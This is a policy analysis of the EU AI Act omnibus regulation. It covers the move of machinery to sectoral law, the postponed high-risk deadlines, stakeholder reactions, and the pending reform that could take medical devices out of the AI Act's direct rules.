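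The company still has to work without harmonised standards for much of this. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to carry out risk assessments anyway, using current technical standards, and to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. For the forklift, this could mean testing whether the camera recognises someone who is crouching or carrying a large box. The company would have no specific duty yet to document where the training images came from, but keeping those records would be sensible because reconstructing them in 2028 could be difficult.

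Machine builders may have lost an advantage in the move to Section B. They can no longer rely on the exemption in Article 111(2) of the AI Act for models already on the market before 2 August 2028, because it covers only duties under that Act. Machinery law normally requires each new unit to meet the rules in force when the manufacturer first supplies it.

A forklift model launched in 2027 might therefore need changes or new paperwork in August 2028, while a diagnostic program launched at the same time could stay on sale as it is. The Commission could avoid this by including a similar exemption in the delegated act, though the regulation doesn't require it to. Trade unions would have reason to object to an exemption, since forklift models can stay in production for many years.

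### The new dates for other high-risk AI

The postponement affects far more companies than the transfer of machinery does.

| Rules | Start before July 2026 | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for sensitive uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |
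| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

In the Commission's proposal, the first two dates were the latest the duties could start, and they could have started earlier if standards and other support had been ready. Lawmakers made the dates fixed, which gives companies more certainty, but the duties will start even if standards are still missing.

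In October 2025, Germany asked for one more year for both products and sensitive uses. The regulation gave products one year and sensitive uses 16 months. Germany also asked that generative AI for industrial use have until August 2027 to mark its output, but the regulation gives providers of existing systems only until 2 December 2026, with no longer period for industry.

### How industry and unions reacted

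In Bitkom's *EU Trilogverhandlungen AI Act* (2026), Susanne Dehmel, a member of the industry association's management, called the deal a good signal for AI in production and mechanical engineering. She expected companies to avoid double testing and documentation, but thought the compromise fell short of what was possible and necessary.

DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) celebrated a "machinery breakthrough" but criticised lawmakers for leaving out medical devices. It claimed that the deal saves a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in duplicate costs in the first year. The association had earlier given that figure as the whole initial cost of complying with the AI Act. Removing duplication can't save that much, because machinery law will require most of the same work. DIGITALEUROPE had argued in April that a move to Section B would preserve all the obligations.

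VDMA got its minimum demand, the move of the Machinery Regulation to Section B, but with an instruction to add new health and safety requirements, which it had opposed. During the talks, it complained that negotiators had burdened the transfer with "complicated new provisions". Workers' protection under the deal now depends mostly on that instruction. Without it, the claim that only the procedure was changing would have been much harder to defend.

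EUROGIP fairly describes the change as one that reorganises duties rather than abolishing them, and whose effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Consumer and worker organisations are less willing to rely on the Commission. BEUC warned in May that machines would escape AI supervision, according to Köver.

Ståhl and Romani, writing for the European Trade Union Confederation in August, argued that the transfer was unnecessary because the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplicate paperwork. They want the Commission to act well before the deadline, publish a timetable with milestones, and show how it will carry over each safeguard. They add that manufacturers also need to know which requirements will apply and how to show compliance, a point on which unions and machine builders largely agree.

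### Where the delegated act stands

Ståhl and Romani wrote that the Commission had "launched a proposal" to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. They probably meant the task lawmakers had given the Commission, because they say in the same article that nobody knows precisely how it will transfer the requirements. No draft of the delegated act seems to be public as of early December 2026.

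The Commission must consult experts from the member states before it adopts the act. Parliament and the Council then have two months to object, and either can extend this by another two. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission therefore has to adopt the act by about the beginning of April 2028.

Adopting it that late would leave manufacturers only a few months to adapt, or less if Parliament or the Council used the full period. BDI estimates that manufacturers need at least 12 months for a single standard. If they need as long for this text, they would need it by August 2027.

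The regulation has no fallback if the Commission misses the deadline or if Parliament or the Council rejects the act. Hacker and colleagues had suggested a return to Section A in such cases, but lawmakers did not include it. Parliament, the Council or a member state could take the Commission to court for failing to act. In the meantime, a forklift manufacturer would have to meet only the existing safety rules in machinery law.

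## Will medical devices leave the AI Act too?

Medical devices could still move to sectoral law, but the July 2026 regulation did not move them. The MDR and IVDR stayed in Section A, so the AI Act's high-risk duties will apply directly to medical AI from 2 August 2028. Before then, the Commission must decide which of these duties device law already covers. Parliament and the Council are working on a reform of the MDR and IVDR that would move both laws to Section B.

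### Why devices stayed in Section A

The Council wanted the AI Act and medical device law to apply in parallel. MedTech Europe, the association of European device makers, wrote on 7 May 2026 that the Council's position had "ultimately prevailed".

Medical devices probably fared differently from machinery partly because negotiators could leave the question of devices to a separate reform. In December 2025, the Commission had proposed moving the MDR and IVDR to Section B as part of a wider reform of both laws. MedTech Europe now calls that reform "the critical vehicle" for the concerns that the omnibus did not resolve.

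The May deal settled only what the omnibus would do. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from 5 June, still treats moving devices to sectoral law as a live proposal and notes that several governments support it. The law firm Gleiss Lutz therefore went too far when it concluded from the deal that the proposed exemption for devices would "not be implemented".

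The omnibus mainly gave manufacturers more time. According to Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026), they have until 2 August 2028 to meet the high-risk duties for AI covered by the MDR or IVDR. Until then, a new tumour program has to pass only the MDR's assessment.

Some older devices are still on sale under certificates from before the MDR. Their transition periods end on 31 December 2027 or 31 December 2028, depending on the risk class, so notified bodies will have to deal with the last of these devices just as the duties start and the first AI assessments arrive. Morgan Lewis also describes new rules, for contracts signed from 25 February 2027, on the quotations and timelines that notified bodies give manufacturers. Notified bodies have questioned whether they have the resources to comply.

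### What Article 2(13) allows

Even if the MDR stays in Section A, its manufacturers may not have to meet every AI Act duty. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission must adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 that limit specific duties for specific high-risk products. The acts have to name the AI systems and the duties concerned, and set the conditions and extent of each limit. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union allows a limit only if it passes two tests:

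1. A Section A law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the AI Act duty in question.
2. The limit does not reduce the AI Act's overall level of protection.

The first test compares the laws duty by duty. Because its wording uses "or", a manufacturer might argue that equal protection of health is enough, even where the AI Act duty also protects against discrimination. The second test makes that argument hard to defend, because the AI Act's overall protection includes fundamental rights.

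Some duties should pass both tests easily. Article 18 of the AI Act requires providers to keep documents for ten years after the system goes on sale. The MDR is stricter, requiring at least ten years from the sale of the last device, and 15 for implants. It also has its own detailed rules on importers, distributors and authorised representatives. The logging duty in Article 12 would probably fail, because the MDR has no general logging duty to replace it.

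Quality management under Article 17 of the AI Act is a harder case. Article 10(9) of the MDR already lists what a device maker's quality system must cover.

| Part of Article 17 | Counterpart in the MDR | Could the MDR replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy for complying with the law and managing changes | Almost the same wording | Yes |
| Design, development and quality control | Planning, design, development and production | Yes |
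| Management of suppliers and other resources | The same | Yes |
| Responsibility of management | The same | Yes |
| Risk management | Risks to health and safety | In part, because privacy and equal treatment are missing |
| Incident reports | Injuries and malfunctions | In part, because breaches of fundamental rights are missing |
| Data management | Analysis of data on how products perform | No, because it does not cover training data |

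Because of the gap on training data, the Commission could not waive all of Article 17. But Article 2(13) allows a limit "to the extent that" sectoral law gives equal protection, so the Commission could waive most of Article 17 and keep the parts on data management and fundamental rights. The maker of the tumour program would then add procedures for those parts to its usual MDR quality system.

The AI Act already contains a similar shortcut for banks. Under Article 17(4), a bank that follows the governance rules in financial law counts as having the required quality system, except for risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The exceptions do not include data management, so device makers could argue that lawmakers have accepted this gap before. But the Commission has to respect the two tests, which did not bind lawmakers when they wrote the AI Act.

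Limiting Article 17 would save manufacturers less work than it might seem, because Article 17(3) already lets them put the AI elements into their MDR quality systems. They would mainly avoid having to prove, point by point, that each MDR procedure also satisfies the AI Act. They would still have to monitor their AI after sale under Article 72, which the Commission cannot limit.

The Commission's guidelines on combining AI Act duties with sectoral procedures are due by 1 August 2027, one day before the delegated acts are due. Unlike the delegated acts, the guidelines cannot remove any duty. The Commission will have to prepare the two together, because advice on fitting Article 17 into an MDR quality system is of little use for any parts of that article that a delegated act removes.

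Manufacturers may not know the result until shortly before the duties start. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act and can extend that period by three more. If the Commission adopts an act on the last possible day, it might not take effect until February 2028. By then, anyone who wants to sell a new device in August 2028 should already have applied for certification.

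If the Commission misses the deadline, device makers face the AI Act's duties in full, whereas a missed deadline for machinery would leave machine builders without the new AI requirements. Device makers therefore have more reason than machine builders to press the Commission to work quickly.

### How AI requirements would enter device law

The change to the AI Act's Annex I is a small part of the Commission's proposal of 16 December 2025, COM(2025) 1023, though it appears in the title. The proposal mainly addresses other problems with the MDR and IVDR. Certification is slow and hard to predict, and some manufacturers have withdrawn devices because of the cost. Europe has more than 38,000 medical technology companies, and about 90% of them are small or medium-sized. Germany and eight other countries had asked for a reform in November 2024.

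Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that if devices were moved to Section B, an AI Act requirement would apply to them only if the Commission made it applicable in a delegated or implementing act. According to Gleiss Lutz, a new Article 5(8) of the MDR would require the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adopts such acts.

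In *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*, Hogan Lovells expects the Commission to use two tools. It could update Annex I of the MDR, which sets general safety and performance requirements for all devices and is separate from the AI Act's Annex I. It could also adopt common specifications on how to meet those requirements.

Suppose the Commission wants to prevent software that detects skin cancer from working badly on dark skin. It could add a sentence to Annex I of the MDR requiring training data to represent the device's intended patients. Notified bodies would check this for every device that uses AI. The Commission could instead adopt a common specification listing the skin types that clinical studies of such software must cover. Manufacturers would have to follow it or justify that their own solution is at least as safe and effective.

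The second tool is more limited, because a common specification only adds detail to what the MDR already requires. It suits rules on faults that harm patients' health, but it would be a weak basis for a new duty to protect patients' privacy or to keep logs for a fixed time.

Hogan Lovells expects "significant parts" of the AI Act's requirements to return in device law. Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, is more confident. Its *Artificial intelligence* says that keeping devices in Section A does not change what developers must do, because the requirements would otherwise have moved into the MDR and IVDR. A TÜV SÜD expert made a similar prediction at a conference in February, according to *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

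These forecasts may well prove right, but the proposal doesn't guarantee it. Under Article 5(8), the Commission would have to consider the AI Act whenever it wrote a relevant act, but it wouldn't have to write one. The older Section B laws have the same weak wording. Lawmakers agreed on much stricter rules for machinery several months after the Commission made this proposal, and Parliament and the Council could copy those rules for devices.

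Some governments want to go in that direction. According to the Council's progress report, they want to "complement" the Commission's powers to lay down AI requirements for devices. But governments also question several of the proposed powers that would let the Commission change annexes, including requirements, through delegated acts. If they removed the power to change the MDR's Annex I and still moved devices to Section B, the Commission would have to rely mostly on common specifications.

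The proposal for devices is stricter than the new law on machinery on one point. Gleiss Lutz notes that notified bodies would have to meet several of the AI Act's requirements before they could assess high-risk AI in devices. These include being independent of the manufacturer and having staff who understand the type of AI and its data.

The proposal would also change how the MDR classifies software. The experts at the February conference expected the change to make classification clearer. But any program that moved down to class I would normally lose its high-risk status and so fall outside the new AI requirements.

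### Does device law already cover the risks?

The main medical argument for the move is that the MDR requires evidence that a device works in patients. Before sale, the manufacturer must do a clinical evaluation, using clinical data to show that the device performs as claimed and that its benefits outweigh its risks. For the tumour program, this could mean comparing its results with confirmed diagnoses. If poor training data make the program miss many tumours, the comparison should reveal this even if nobody has examined the training data.

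MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives two examples. The first is AI software that examines tissue samples for cancer. Its maker already has to prove clinical validity and monitor safety throughout the product's life, and MedTech Europe says a separate AI assessment would duplicate this without adding "a single meaningful patient safety check". The second is a glucose monitor that uses AI. A wrong reading endangers the patient whether the sensor or the software is at fault, so MedTech Europe wants device law to deal with both.

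The glucose monitor is a good argument for having one body assess the whole device, which Article 43(3) of the AI Act already provides for. The separate assessment that MedTech Europe warns about therefore doesn't exist. MedTech Europe's point about clinical validity is stronger, because doctors learn more about cancer software from a good clinical study than from a file describing its training data.

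Clinical studies are much less reliable for small groups of patients. Suppose a study tests a tumour-detection program on 1,000 people with tumours, and the program detects the tumours in 900 of them. Only 20 of the 1,000 belong to an ethnic minority, and the program misses the tumours in 4 of those. Its miss rate for the minority is twice the average, but with so few patients this could easily be chance. Article 10 of the AI Act would require the manufacturer to examine the training data as well. If the data contained almost no scans from that minority, the manufacturer would have a reason to collect more before anyone could prove harm.

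A program's performance can also change after sale. If a hospital replaces its scanner, a program that used to find 90% of tumours might find only 80%. Monitoring after sale may not reveal this, because a doctor who relies on the program won't report a tumour that nobody has noticed. The automatic logs required by the AI Act could help the manufacturer see that the program began to flag fewer scans after the hospital replaced its scanner.

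There is little evidence on how well the MDR catches such faults, and nobody seems to have counted how many AI errors notified bodies find or miss. The Commission evaluated the MDR and IVDR as a whole for its proposal and found that the regulations had improved the safety and performance of devices. But it also found that notified bodies differed in their practices and that incomplete or unevenly assessed clinical evidence was causing problems. These findings support the industry's claim that device law protects patients, but weaken its claim that existing checks are enough for AI.

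Health Action International, a patient and consumer health group, warned in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), published before Parliament's March vote, that medical AI would keep the "high-risk" label but lose any meaningful high-risk obligations. The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME) and the hospital federation HOPE also objected. The move has practical consequences for doctors and hospitals because they act on the program's output. Article 13 of the AI Act requires instructions to state, where appropriate, how well a system works for particular groups of people. The MDR requires instructions to cover a device's performance and limits, but not specifically its results by group.

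Health Action International's warning would be correct only until the Commission's new acts applied, and clinical evaluation and the notified body's check would continue throughout. Gilbert, an expert interviewed by Medical Device Network, welcomes bringing the AI requirements into the MDR and wants rules on human oversight there, but is unsure "when and if" this will happen.

Heavy regulation can also harm patients. The Commission warns that it may lead manufacturers, especially small ones, to delay devices or stop supplying them. If the paperwork makes a company give up a useful cancer program, patients don't benefit from the bias test it would have had to pass. However, the shortages so far arose under the MDR, before any AI Act duties applied to devices. They are a good reason to simplify device law, but they don't show that the AI Act's requirements would cause more shortages.

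### Where the reform stands

Both Parliament and the Council moved forward in late 2026. *EU-Staaten einigen sich auf gemeinsame Position*, in Pharmazeutische Zeitung, reports that EU health ministers agreed on a common position. The Council adopted it on 8 December, according to *Medizinprodukte*, a statement by TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies. The association welcomed some changes but warned of fewer independent checks and lower safety requirements for AI. Its criticism suggests that the Council has kept at least part of the plan to limit how the AI Act applies to medical devices.

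TÜV-Verband had already warned in September, in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), of a "sector exit" for medical devices while attention was on the wider reform. The association timed the warning for a meeting of health ministers and accused politicians of wanting to demand AI tests while deleting AI rules. MedTech Europe had answered the same objection in the spring, arguing that a move to Section B would not reduce "oversight, control or safety verifications" but would apply them within device law.

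TÜV-Verband's complaint about the procedure has some merit. As with the omnibus, the Commission did not carry out an impact assessment and estimated only the savings. It reasoned that the key features of device law would stay the same. That may be true, but taking a whole sector out of the AI Act's direct rules is a major change to that Act.

Parliament's public health committee is in charge. Its lead negotiator is Oliver Schenk, a German member of the European People's Party, which pushed for the move during the omnibus talks. Maria Guzenina, a Finnish Social Democrat, is responsible for the consumer protection committee's opinion. The public health committee has approved a version close to the Commission's, as RAPS reported.

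Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote in December. This was probably the committee vote, because in June the full Parliament was aiming to vote in early 2027. Parliament can start negotiating with the Council once it has settled its position.

The move to Section B now looks more likely than not. Parliament voted for it in March 2026 as part of the Annex I merger, and several governments support it for devices. The Council's refusal in May does not bind it in this separate law. It is less certain whether lawmakers will attach a deadline and a list of duties, as they did for machinery.

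Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* also expects the reform to be the main place for settling how the two sets of rules fit together, and stresses that the necessary acts and standards must be ready before 2 August 2028. If the move took effect by then but the Commission's acts did not, new medical AI would be high-risk but subject to no specific AI duties. If the move came later, manufacturers would first have to comply with the AI Act directly and then switch to the new rules in device law. Gilbert expects a "disorderly transition" either way.

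The maker of a tumour program planned for late 2028 can't wait for the outcome. Documenting the training data and testing the program on different groups of patients now would be sensible, because the company would need this work under the AI Act and probably under a revised MDR. It has less reason to set up separate AI Act paperwork for quality management, which a delegated act under Article 2(13) or a move to Section B could make unnecessary.
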